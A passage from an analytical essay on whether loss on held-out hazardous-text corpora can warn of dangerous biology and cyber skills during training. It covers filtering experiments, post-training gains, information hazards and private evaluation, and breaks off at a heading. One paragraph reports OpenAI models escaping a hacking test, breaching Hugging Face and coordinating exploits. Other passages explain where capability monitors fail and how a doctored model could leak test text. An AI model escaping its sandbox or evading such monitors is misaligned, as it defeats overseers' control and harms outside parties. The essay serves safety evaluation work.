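The final gap of 0.107 nats is about 5 percent of the unfiltered model's viral loss. The smallest jump that the illustrative monitor described earlier could reliably detect was 2.8 percent, so removing every viral protein from the training data changed the loss by less than twice that amount. If the monitor's error margins applied here, it would probably miss the effect of adding a few thousand sequences to a collection that already held hundreds of thousands.

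### When one family dominates the average

Viral loss rose on average, but the change varied widely between viruses. Among viral families with at least 20 held-out proteins, one accounted for about 77.5 percent of the total increase at 3 billion parameters. The next largest contributor accounted for 6.6 percent.

The make-up of the test set made this worse. The researchers sampled several groups of viruses in roughly equal numbers, so the dominant family supplied 18 percent of the held-out proteins but only about 3 percent of the viral proteins that the filter removed from training. If the 77.5 percent holds for the whole test set, loss rose by about 0.75 nats on that family and 0.05 on everything else. If the test set had contained the family in the same proportion as the removed data, the average rise between the same two models would have been about 0.07 nats instead of 0.173.

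The most worrying viruses, those on government control lists, made up one of the five held-out groups and had little effect on the average loss. At 650 million parameters, filtering raised the loss on this group by 0.070 nats, which contributed only about 0.007 nats to the overall average increase of 0.125 nats. If a model had learned about only these pathogens, the average would have moved by less than a fifth of the illustrative alarm limit.

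The same family also supplied 6 of the 31 viral mutation datasets in one of the skill tests, and those 6 account for about half of the total fall in correlation at 3 billion parameters. It was the only family in which the researchers could be confident that performance had fallen. Much of the apparent lead of loss over skill may therefore come from this one family.

This family stands out because the unfiltered models predicted it best, with a loss of 1.05 nats at the largest size, compared with 1.64 on the next best family. More generally, filtering tended to reduce performance more on families that the unfiltered model predicted well. Models had learned little about some other families even with the data, so removing it made little difference.

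One remedy is to track each part of a reference corpus separately, but this increases false alarms. The study had 30 categories with at least 20 held-out proteins. If each had its own alarm with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, and the errors were independent, an ordinary run would set off at least one alarm 79 percent of the time. Keeping the overall rate at 5 percent would mean lowering each category's rate to about 0.17 percent. An alarm would then require a larger gap, and an average over 20 documents is already noisy. A developer would do better to choose a few groups in advance, according to the harm they could do, and give each one enough documents.

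The held-out text would need to cover the hazards directly. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, loss rose mainly on those families and changed little on the rest. Loss on a corpus about one group of pathogens may therefore show almost nothing about what a model has learned about another.

### What perplexity measures besides exposure

Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* that the scarcity of viral proteins in training data only partly explains a model's high loss on them. They calculated that cellular proteins outnumber viral ones by about 119 to 1 in the kind of data used for the ESM models.

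They tested the model ESMC-600M on 1,723 cellular proteins that databases had released after the model, so it could not have trained on them. The median perplexity was 5.3 on these, 3.2 on older cellular proteins and 15.3 on viral proteins. Loss was therefore about 0.5 nats higher on new cellular proteins than on older ones, and roughly another 1.1 nats higher on viral proteins. The new cellular proteins may have close relatives in the training data, so the model may have seen similar sequences. The comparison still shows that a model can predict an unseen sequence fairly well if the sequence follows familiar patterns.

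Domain loss can therefore fall because of material from outside the domain. In Maiwald's experiment, the widest filter also removed non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, which raised the largest model's viral loss by a further 0.086 nats, half as much as removing the viruses themselves. In text, a model's loss on virology papers might fall because its developer added general molecular biology to the training data. The drop could still be a valid warning, since knowledge can be useful to an attacker wherever the model got it. But the developer could not tell from the loss alone whether hazardous documents had entered the training data.

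Larger models also improved unevenly. Bigot and colleagues measured the share of proteins from human-infecting viruses on which perplexity was below 5, a level typical of cellular proteins. The share rose from about 5 percent at 300 million parameters to 17 percent at 6 billion. It rose by roughly 60 percentage points in two families but hardly changed in several others. One of the two also dominated Maiwald's results, and Bigot and colleagues suggest that it benefits from having many counterparts among cellular proteins. The composition problem therefore also appears in a separate set of models that nobody had filtered for the experiment.

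They also compared perplexity with a simple classifier that used the model's internal activity to recognise viral proteins. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the classifier caught 88 to 97 percent of viral proteins when applied to the largest model in each of three families. Perplexity alone caught 27 to 39 percent. The gap shows that a model can hold a lot of information about a subject that is not reflected in its loss, although recognising a virus is not itself a dangerous skill.

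### Skills that did not follow the loss

Wei and colleagues found a similar gap in the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. The model's output probabilities were almost useless for predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses, with a rank correlation of 0.034. When the researchers fitted a linear formula to the model's internal activity, the correlation rose to 0.159, about the same as that of a protein model whose developers had not excluded viruses.

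The researchers fitted the formula to laboratory data, so not all of the 0.16 correlation came from Evo 2. As a control, they applied the same method to Llama 3.1, a text model with no special training on DNA, and got a correlation of about 0.10. The difference, about 0.06, is a better estimate of what Evo 2 contributed.

The difference between loss and skill is clearer in their virulence test. Further training made perplexity on the relevant viruses drop sharply, but the best correlation between predicted and measured virulence improved by only 5 percent. The researchers concluded that perplexity may be a poor proxy for what a model has encoded about virulence. A monitor tracking perplexity would have raised an alarm over a change that barely affected the model's ability to predict virulence. It could also have missed what the model had already encoded before perplexity fell. However, the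 test covered only one type of virus. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary of the work, Wei, Siegel and Henderson add that Evo 2's predictions about mutations remain far too unreliable for practical misuse.

In *ViroBench*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared models' loss with the quality of the sequences the models generated. They tested 66 DNA and RNA models on viral tasks, and also measured loss and generation quality for those that could generate sequences. Loss was measured in bits per base, the genetic counterpart of bits per byte. Guessing evenly among the four bases gives a loss of 2 bits, and the largest version of Evo 2 scored about 1.87 on the longest genomes, so even a leading model was only slightly better than guessing.

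Two models with nearly the same loss could generate very different sequences. HyenaDNA and GenomeOcean both had a loss of about 1.96 bits per base on the longest genomes. But when the researchers had them continue long stretches of protein-coding sequence, GenomeOcean's mix of short letter combinations diverged from the natural mix 4.6 times as much as HyenaDNA's, by a standard measure. Evo 2 had one of the lowest losses, but only 1.4 percent of its short continuations met the basic rules for a protein-coding sequence.

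*ViroBench* also reports correlations between how well each model classifies viruses and how closely its generated sequences match natural ones. Neither is a measure of loss, so the correlations cannot show whether loss predicts skill. One classification result is relevant to filtering, because AIDO.DNA, whose training data contained no viral sequences, classified viruses about as well as some models that had trained on them. Ye and colleagues suggest that it learned from the remains of ancient viruses embedded in the genomes of other organisms.

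### How far this applies to text

The composition problem applies equally to text, because it comes from averaging. The effect of model size seems to carry over too. As in the text experiments, removing a subject from the training data produced a larger gap in loss in larger models, so the trend is less likely to be specific to language.

The link between loss and skill probably carries over less well to text models. A sequence model's prediction of a mutation's effect is a single subtraction between probabilities of the kind used to compute the loss. A text model has to recall a fact, relate it to a user's problem and write a usable answer, and later training can change each of those steps. Sequence models are therefore a favourable case for the proposal, but even in them the same rise in loss went with different changes in skill depending on model size.

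The subject is also much easier to define for biological sequences than for prose. Public databases record which organism a protein comes from, and standard software can find near copies by comparing sequences letter by letter. Hazardous prose has no such catalogue. Two experts might disagree about whether a paper on vaccine production belongs in the corpus, and a search for copies might miss a good paraphrase.

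The models were also small. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the 3-billion-parameter version took about 6 × 10^21 operations, and a frontier run of 10^26 would take about 18,000 times as many. Maiwald and colleagues also caution that their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. No existing benchmark for such models converts a change in loss, or in any of the other measures they used, into a level of biological risk.

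## What released models show about skills that pretraining loss misses

A protein model is mostly finished once it has learned to predict sequences, but a chatbot gets much of its practical ability later, from post-training and from the tools its developer connects to it. Tracking loss only until the end of pretraining misses those gains. Tracking can continue through post-training, but the loss then doesn't mean quite what it did during pretraining.

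### How skill can rise without a fall in loss

Some improvements cannot affect the loss, because loss depends only on the text and the model's parameters. Giving a finished model a search engine, more time to reason or more attempts at a problem can greatly change its performance, but its loss on any given virology paper stays the same. For example, a model that solves a problem half the time would solve it at least once in three independent attempts seven times out of eight. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise among the factors that substantially change a model's performance. Similarly, the filtered models could answer biology questions once the prompt included the abstract.

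Reinforcement learning changes the parameters, but it rewards the model's own answers and actions rather than its predictions of other people's writing. The effect can be large on long tasks. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90 percent of the time completes the whole task only 12 percent of the time. If it learns to notice and repair four out of five of its mistakes, each step succeeds 98 percent of the time and the whole task 67 percent. Expert text shows little of this skill because papers and manuals mostly report what worked and leave out the failed commands.

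The security company Irregular saw this kind of skill in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how the model kept track of an attack in progress, read its tools' output correctly and recovered from failed approaches. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one of the tests, CyScenarioBench. A few months later, the leading closed models began to solve parts of it. A test gives no warning while every model scores zero, so a leading indicator would be most useful then. But if the missing skill was recovering from errors, loss on security papers would have been a weak indicator of it.

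Even scores on knowledge tests can rise without new text on the subject. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on an earlier model, found that reinforcement learning on visual tasks improved scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two text-only tests with difficult academic questions. The model most likely got better at using knowledge it already had.

Post-training can also raise the loss while leaving knowledge intact, by making a model put more probability on its top choice. Suppose that at some point in expert papers one word comes next 60 percent of the time, a second 30 percent and a third 10 percent. A pretrained model that has learned these frequencies exactly has an average loss of 0.90 nats there. If post-training changes the three probabilities to 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the average loss rises to 1.21 nats, although the model's top choice is right just as often as before. This rise would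 look like forgetting to anyone tracking the loss, and it could hide a real improvement of 0.2 nats elsewhere in the text.

Format also shifts the loss, because a post-trained model last trained on conversations, which a bare journal article doesn't resemble. Dividing domain loss by general loss removes only the part of the shift that affects all text equally. A developer whose reinforcement learning is mostly programming and tool use has little reason to expect an equal shift, especially between ordinary prose and text about software vulnerabilities.

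### One pretraining run, three hacking scores

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, comes close to a natural experiment on the effect of post-training. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of K3, with substantially more computation spent on reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, reports that Moonshot did no new pretraining and kept K3's 2.8 trillion parameters. The model's score on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis still rose from about 44 to about 55. It gained more on tasks that require using tools than on some tests of knowledge and scientific reasoning, as one would expect if post-training mainly improves the use of knowledge.

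The model's hacking ability rose much more. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of an in-house test built on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Moonshot found that success rose steadily as post-training grew. It traced the rise to security material in the reinforcement learning tasks and in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. For the public release, it removed that material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

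K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent, and the released version solved 81 percent (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). An outside test also suggests that K3 was a fairly modest starting point. The US standards agency NIST reports that K3 reached step 17, on average, of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

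Moonshot does not appear to have published the loss on cyber text for any of these models, so we can only infer what a monitor would have recorded. If all three models share one pretraining run, they had the same loss on cyber text at the end of it. Even a perfect curve from loss to score would then predict the same score for all three, but they scored 33.3, 81 and 90.5 percent.

A monitor that ran through mid-training would probably have shown loss on security text falling further in the version that trained on the security material, as loss on medical papers did in the filtering experiments. Moonshot could have used the difference to check that its filter had worked, but it would have reflected only the drop from 90.5 to 81 percent when the security material was removed. The model gained 57 points in all, and 48 of them survived the removal, so most of the gain must have come from general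 programming practice or from security material that the filter missed. If it came from general practice, the monitor could have been falsely reassuring, showing high loss on cyber text for a model that solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

It isn't clear that removing the data made a difference. The scores Constantin reports from this test, including 85.7 percent for the rival model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, all equal 7, 17, 18 or 19 out of 21, so the test may have had as few as 21 tasks. If so, the model's score fell by only two tasks when the data was removed. Chance could easily explain that drop, but it could not plausibly explain a rise from 7 tasks to 17.

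General programming scores would have given little warning. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 percent, about 5 points above K3's 55.95. The growth in hacking ability did show up on a hacking test that Moonshot ran over the course of post-training.

### Biology tests with no human left to beat

The biology tests have a different problem. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and gave the later checkpoint four knowledge tests.

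| Test | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, with images | 52.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work on selected high-concern pathogens | 64.7% |
| World Class Bio | Knowledge that only a handful of experts have | 53.2% |

The model outscored every human expert on all four tests, except for one person who had answered only two questions on the last test. Earlier OpenAI models had already done so on every test but the first, so comparing models with experts no longer distinguishes one release from the next. The scores still can, because the model missed between a third and a half of the available marks.

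Loss has no human ceiling, and it would also be measured on the same documents for every model. SecureBio's comparisons are less even because models refused some questions. GPT-5.4 refused 35 percent of the pathogen questions but did better than the new model on those it answered, and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from which questions each model answered.

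Loss would distinguish such similar models only if it were falling fast enough. If it fell as fast as OpenAI's loss on code did before early 2026, two models released two months apart would differ by about 0.004 nats, barely more than the measurement error in the earlier illustration. At the faster pace since then, they would differ by about 0.026 nats. Loss on biology text may not fall at either pace. If the newer model reuses the older one's pretraining, as K3.1 Pro did, the two models have the same pretraining loss.

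A lower loss would also be hard to interpret. A test score of 52 percent is informative partly because human virologists have taken the same test. There is no human loss on the virology literature to compare with, so a developer could say that one model predicts the papers better than another, but not that either predicts them as well as an expert would.

Loss also could not replace the rest of SecureBio's week of testing. Three biologists spent about 22 hours in conversation with the checkpoints, and agents worked through tasks that require planning and execution, such as designing viral DNA fragments and running protein-design software. The model refused so many of the protein-design tasks that the results were hard to interpret, although in one task it stated a refusal in every run and still often supplied much of the workflow. A loss alarm during pretraining might have helped OpenAI arrange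 a longer testing period, but OpenAI hardly needed one to know that biology tests would be necessary, because its earlier models had already beaten the experts.

### Knowledge, refusals and harm

Domain loss could at best measure a model's knowledge, and a model's danger to the public also depends on how much of that knowledge it gives users. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured knowledge, defence and harm separately in twelve commercial models. It tested knowledge with 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry and adjusted the results for difficulty. It tested defence in 298 conversations in which an automated attacker pressed for dangerous help over five rounds, and another language model scored the resistance from 0 to 100. It measured harm with 200 open questions and scored how usable the answers were whenever the model complied.

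Models with equal knowledge could behave very differently. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had nearly the same knowledge score, but Claude scored 89.9 for defence and DeepSeek 60.2. Much of that gap comes from outside the model. The service returned nothing in about two thirds of Claude's turns, which suggests a separate filter, and the study counts an empty response as a refusal. In the scenarios where Claude answered every turn, it scored 69.4. Those scenarios may have been milder, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the gap between the models themselves is smaller than the gap between their headline scores.

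Knowledge was also a poor guide to how usable the answers were. The rank correlation was 0.47, and with only twelve models it could easily be zero. Usability varied little in any case, from 69 to 78 points. (Three human experts ranked a sample of the answers in roughly the same order as the judging model but scored them 18 points lower on average, so only the comparisons between models mean much.)

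A training monitor is best placed to address the theft of a model before release, and refusals matter less there because a thief can train the model to stop refusing. Knowledge is therefore the right thing to measure for that purpose, though measuring it is not sufficient. Jin and colleagues' results also give some reason to doubt that hazardous text is needed. Only 304 of their questions concern specific hazards, and the other 92 percent are ordinary science. Accuracy on the 304 ranked the models almost as the full set did, with a correlation of 0.93, so loss on a harmless science corpus might rank models about as well as loss on a dangerous one. It would be less likely to reveal a model that improves at one hazardous subject and nowhere else, which is what the proposal is meant to detect.

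### Loss as a trigger, field by field

Defenders of the metric can accept all of this and reply that loss was only meant for deciding when to test. An inaccurate estimate of how dangerous a model is would then be acceptable, provided it still leads the developer to test in time. The developer could also measure the loss again after each phase of training.

Repeating the measurement would help with mid-training, where the model still learns by predicting text. After reinforcement learning, the old forecast no longer applies, and developers would need a record of earlier models at the same stage, which few will have. Repeating the measurement doesn't show the effects of search, tools or longer reasoning, so a rule to test the model again whenever those change would be more useful than any loss curve.

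The case for using loss as a trigger for further tests is strongest in biology. Much of the help a model can give an attacker there is written knowledge, and the decisive tests are slow and expensive, so an inexpensive way to decide when to run them is worth having. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the work. An alarm based on knowledge would therefore often lead to tests that find little, which is acceptable if its purpose is only to prompt testing. But the leading developers already have reason to run those tests on every major model. The alarm would be more useful to a company whose models are still below expert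 level, or to one that filters biology out of its training data and wants to know if the filter has failed.

The same argument is plausible for chemistry, where materials and laboratory work also limit an attacker, but it rests on less evidence. None of the text experiments described above used chemistry as the removed subject. Chemistry would need its own corpus, because a model's rank in one science can differ from its rank in another. In Jin and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second of twelve models in chemistry and ninth in biology. The filter may again explain some of that difference, since empty replies counted as wrong answers. Chemistry scores also leave more room for improvement, with accuracy ranging from 44 to 79.5 percent, compared with 67 to 88 percent in biology.

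This reply is weak for cyber capabilities. Even old models score almost the same on public questions that test security knowledge. In a small trial by Jin and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 all scored above 98 percent. The skill that matters grows during reinforcement learning, as K3.1 Pro shows. Developers can measure it directly, because software can run a hacking test and check the result without a laboratory or human volunteers. Loss on security text is still worth recording early in pretraining, before a model can use tools well enough to attempt such a test, but after that the test gives a better warning.

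Trouble has occurred at that later stage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal hacking test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, weeks earlier models still in training had begun to coordinate exploits through shared infrastructure, after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks. OpenAI discovered this because the activity caused an outage.

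## The information hazard of assembling the reference text

Loss looks most useful as a trigger in biology, where a leaked collection of hazardous text could also do great harm. Anyone building a reference corpus therefore has to weigh the warning it might provide against the danger of having the text in one place.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. The most obvious kind is a data hazard, where specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint, are dangerous. A corpus of published papers would mostly pose what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. An adversary has to search through many ways to do harm for the ones most likely to work. Pointing to a few promising ones shortens that search, even if every fact involved is already public.

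### Three ways a corpus could do harm

A reference corpus gathers scattered material. If specialists spent six months choosing 1,000 papers out of several million, a thief would get the result of their work in an afternoon, even though every paper was already in a library.

The selection also shows what the specialists think matters, which becomes a bigger problem as the corpus improves. In the earlier illustration, 100 practical passages were enough to detect a change that would otherwise take about 20,000 documents. But those 100 passages are what an attacker would most want, and they are easy to copy and quick to read.

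Finally, someone could train a model on the text. O'Brien and colleagues did this to test their safeguards, using 24,453 biology documents that another project had collected. Models that had not previously been trained on the subject largely resisted this training, even after 10,000 steps. But every safeguard failed when the researchers also put a relevant passage in the prompt, and a stolen corpus could supply both the training text and the passage. A corpus of 1,000 documents would be weaker training data because it would be only about a twenty-fourth the size of that collection.

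How much harm a leak would do is disputed. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that hands-on skill and laboratory work remain substantial barriers, though they cite an analysis that describes these barriers as overstated. The harm would depend largely on who gets the text, since a lone amateur would still lack the skill to use it, whereas an organised group could pool expertise and equipment. A leak would also be permanent, because high-risk biological data "can't be recalled" once it reaches the open web (Axios, *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

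### A ladder from harmless text to secrets

A developer can lower the risk by using less dangerous text, but the loss is then less informative. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts pathogen data into five levels, which could serve as a template. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest covers data about changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. The paper grades sequences and measurements rather than prose, and it presents the levels as hypotheses that still need testing. Three levels are probably enough for text.

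The least hazardous option is to use text from a proxy domain such as ordinary medicine. Loss on medical papers would measure how well a model is learning a technical subject from its literature. It would show whether the monitor works at all and might detect a broad improvement in biology, but a model could learn a great deal about one pathogen without this loss changing much. If the held-out text leaked, the developer would only have to replace it, so outsiders could check the whole method.

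The middle level is professional literature closely related to the hazard, such as published virology or writing on software security. Loss on this text would measure the background knowledge that an expert would bring to a dangerous project, much of which also has peaceful uses. If the collection leaked, it would serve as a reading list. The developer could make that list less useful by sampling papers at random from a broad field instead of asking experts to choose the most important ones.

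The most hazardous reference text is sensitive material that a government holds and may have classified. Loss on this text would come closest to measuring the knowledge of real concern. Little of it should be on the web, so an unexpected fall in loss would suggest that the model had inferred some of it or that secrets had entered the training data. A leak could lead to deaths. The equivalent in cybersecurity is a description of an unpatched software flaw. An attacker can use it without a laboratory, but it becomes much less useful once the software's maker fixes the flaw.

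### What earlier projects published and withheld

Li, Pan and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they developed *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the source of O'Brien and colleagues' biology questions. They wanted a public test of hazardous knowledge that would not itself teach any, so they wrote questions about the precursors of that knowledge, neighbouring topics and separate components of it. The 4,157 questions cost more than $200,000 to develop.

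At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. Experts also flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the project dropped those immediately. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed every question in those fields to decide whether it revealed too much. Outside lawyers then helped check the benchmark against American export controls.

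Li and colleagues kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions as a private test. Two open models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after a procedure meant to erase hazardous knowledge. This is good evidence that moderately hazardous text can stand in for more dangerous material, although it comes from test scores rather than losses.

The neighbouring field may have to be narrower than biology as a whole, because a general biology corpus might not show a change that a virology corpus would. In the same experiment, the procedure cut the smaller model's score on a virology test from 52.4 to 22.9 percent, slightly worse than guessing, but its college biology score barely moved, from 65.3 to 64.6.

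For the erasing procedure, Li and colleagues also collected the published papers behind the biology questions and a contrasting set of general biology papers, similar to the matched corpus a monitor would use. Researchers have to register to get the hazardous set. That set would make a poor reference corpus as it stands, because the papers are public and many models have probably trained on them.

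O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but, "in an abundance of caution", withheld the text that their filter removed. That text came from public sources, so they were mainly withholding the selection. In their shorter account, they explain that they could be fairly open about the rest because the knowledge they tested is a proxy and not unsafe in itself.

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, May 2026) gives some idea of how much relevant material is already public. The team searched 52,713 biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) by keyword for research that someone could use to cause harm, and kept 2,361. Using titles and abstracts, GPT-4.1 then scored each of the 1,000 most recent papers from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, three times. The average score reached 3 on at least one criterion for 232 of these papers.

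That percentage applies only to papers selected by the keywords. If the same rate held for the other 1,361, flagged papers would make up about 1 percent of the whole collection. The scores are also not very reliable. When GPT-4.1 repeated its scoring, its results were consistent enough to support even tentative conclusions on only 8 of the 17 criteria. A second model gave the same papers an average score of 0.19, while GPT-4.1 gave them 1.16.

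Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they read no full texts and did not have human experts check their work on a large scale. They also covered only English-language preprints from one server, and measured what information is available rather than what anyone could do with it. They suggest using the method to decide what to remove from training data. It could also find candidates for a reference corpus, but experts would have to review them, and the list of flagged papers would itself be an attention hazard.

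### Who should hold the text

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to hold the corpus. The developer can then score every checkpoint within minutes, without the model leaving its computers. But the developer's staff would have access to the corpus, and could leak it or accidentally include it in the training data. Each developer that built its own corpus would also create another collection to guard.

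A trusted third party could instead hold one corpus for everyone and return only a number. But the developer won't hand over its model, and the third party shouldn't hand over its text. Many proposals for outside audits protect the developer's secrets but not the evaluator's, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025).

A secure enclave could protect both. It is a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it, and produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks the fingerprint, sends in its files and approves the code, and the enclave then releases only the agreed result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial in which what was then the UK's AI Safety Institute supplied biology questions and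 Anthropic supplied a model. The evaluation ran in under two hours, but both sides used public stand-ins for their secrets, and the model was GPT-2, which is very small.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot that tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private safety prompts that no model had ever processed. Staff at AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, decrypted and judged the answers. A loss measurement would be simpler because it would produce no answers to judge.

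AVERI still had to trust Google. Outsiders could not inspect all of Google's code, so they could not fully rule out that the code copied the prompts. Google also ran the cloud that hosted the enclave and the service that verified its signature. The pilot used a single graphics chip, but a frontier model would need many working together, and Trask and colleagues name that as their next goal. They say legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck, rather than computation. A monitor that ran the same code at every checkpoint might need most of that approval only once.

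Cryptography could in principle replace the enclave. *PrivaDE* (2025) describes a protocol for data marketplaces in which a model owner and a data owner compute a score, based partly on average loss, while keeping their inputs private. But according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), such methods still require a lot of computation for generative models, and enclaves are more promising.

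Classified text would almost certainly have to stay with a government, so the developer would have to send the model there for testing. Health researchers already use a similar arrangement, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a trusted research environment. Approved users bring their code to the data, and only checked results leave. The government would then have to protect a frontier model as well as its own secrets. It might manage this once or twice during a training run, but it is unlikely to do so at every checkpoint.

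Developers may be able to use classified knowledge without running every checkpoint on it. The US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the agency could share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts with no false alarms, and the agency checked the results.

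A government could similarly help by measuring a few models' loss on both its secret text and a shareable reference corpus, then telling developers only whether the two losses move together.

### How much a score gives away

A monitor needs only one average loss per checkpoint from the corpus holder to raise an alarm, and finer scores reveal much more about the text. The holder can calculate the standard error and the median change itself.

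Reporting the loss on each token would reveal the entire text to the developer. The developer has the model, so it can compute the probability of every possible next token. If the reported loss on a token is 4.61 nats, the model gave it a probability of about 0.01, and if the loss is reported to enough decimal places, usually only one token will match. The developer adds that token to the text and repeats this to the end of the document.

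The loss on each document could identify a public text, though it would not reveal an unknown one. Suppose that a developer computes the loss on a million papers, and that the losses vary as in the earlier illustration, with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats between documents and 0.1 nats in the change from one checkpoint to the next. If the holder reports a typical document's loss to two decimal places, about 8,000 papers will match. If the changes are independent, about 320 will still match after a second checkpoint and 13 after a third, and the developer will probably have found the paper after a fourth.

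*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) warns that someone could reverse-engineer summarised results, and recommends differential privacy, which adds carefully chosen noise. Even an average can leak information. If the holder replaces one document out of 1,000, anyone who sees the average before and after can multiply the change by 1,000 to get the difference between the two documents' losses. Rounding the average to the nearest 0.01 nats would usually hide this difference. It would add an error of only about 0.003 nats, which hardly matters to a monitor whose combined error is 0.023.

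A dishonest developer might submit a doctored model whose loss jumps if a certain phrase appears in the corpus. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* notes more generally that a model inside an enclave can still leak private inputs through its outputs. If the holder caps the loss at 10 nats and rounds it to 0.01, each score has about 1,000 possible values and can carry at most about 10 bits of information. A thousand scores could then carry at most about 10,000 bits, equivalent to a few pages of well-compressed text. The holder could reduce this further by returning fewer scores.

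### Canary strings, access logs and replacement texts

A canary string is a long random code that the holder puts in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any file that contains it. They can also check whether a model has trained on a leaked copy by measuring its loss on the string. If the string has 32 characters, each chosen at random from 16 possibilities, a model that was not trained on it should have a total loss of at least about 89 nats. A much lower loss would be strong evidence of a leak.

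The method fails if someone removes the string or paraphrases the text, and it cannot detect copies of public papers that came from elsewhere. Anyone who knows the string can also use it to search for leaked files, so the holder should not publish it.

To guard against theft, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant logs of who opened which data, alerts for unusual behaviour such as a surge in downloads, and decoy records that no legitimate user would need. Logs work only if every tool and storage system keeps them, and alerts produce false alarms until the system has a good record of normal use. A reference corpus should be easier to monitor than a research database, because a program can compute the loss without anyone reading the text. Once the corpus is complete, the holder should question anyone who tries to open a file.

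The holder will also need to replace texts as copies leak into training data and the field advances. To keep the record continuous, the holder should score the old and new versions on the same saved checkpoints and adjust for the difference. Replacing a large batch at once reveals less about any one document. A reserve of texts that no model has processed, like the prompts that Trask and colleagues used, helps check whether a fall in loss on older texts comes from leakage. The holder should delete retired hazardous texts, because publishing them would reveal which texts were selected.

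### Whether to build the corpus at all

The argument against building a corpus is that it creates a danger as soon as it exists, while its benefit is uncertain. The benefit is uncertain because leading developers have reason to run biology tests anyway, and Jin and colleagues' results suggest that harmless text might work nearly as well as hazardous text. A secret collection that is widely known to exist could also attract thieves, since, as Bostrom points out, an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

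Supporters can reply that developers already build classifiers to find the same material. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested several ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in Anthropic's training data. One method, very close to the proposed measurement, compares a document's perplexity under a model trained on harmful text with its perplexity under an ordinary model, and flags the document if the specialised model predicts it much better.

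This reply is weaker than it looks, because a classifier doesn't require a collection chosen by experts. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless examples. Their results give a reason for caution about building a reference corpus the same way. The classifier that did best on the artificial documents did not improve the filter when they applied it to real training data, possibly because real documents differ from artificial ones.

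A developer that filters its training data could draw a reference corpus at random from the documents it removed, then delete the rest. The text would already be out of the training data, and a random sample would not show which documents experts consider most important. The sample would include some harmless text that the filter removed by mistake and lack any hazardous text that it missed. Still, domain loss is likely to be most sensitive in models with filtered training data, so developers that filter have the best case for building a corpus. Other developers could use a broad sample of professional literature, and no company seems to have much reason to collect the most sensitive material itself.

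## Whether developers could report domain loss to regulators

As of December 2026, no major law or official code appears to require developers to share domain loss readings with a government. The European Union's rules allow for such reporting, though, and several American bills would create an agency that could request the readings. Under most of these rules, a developer informs the government around the time it releases a model or starts using it, which is late for a warning that should arrive during training.

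### What current rules and proposals cover

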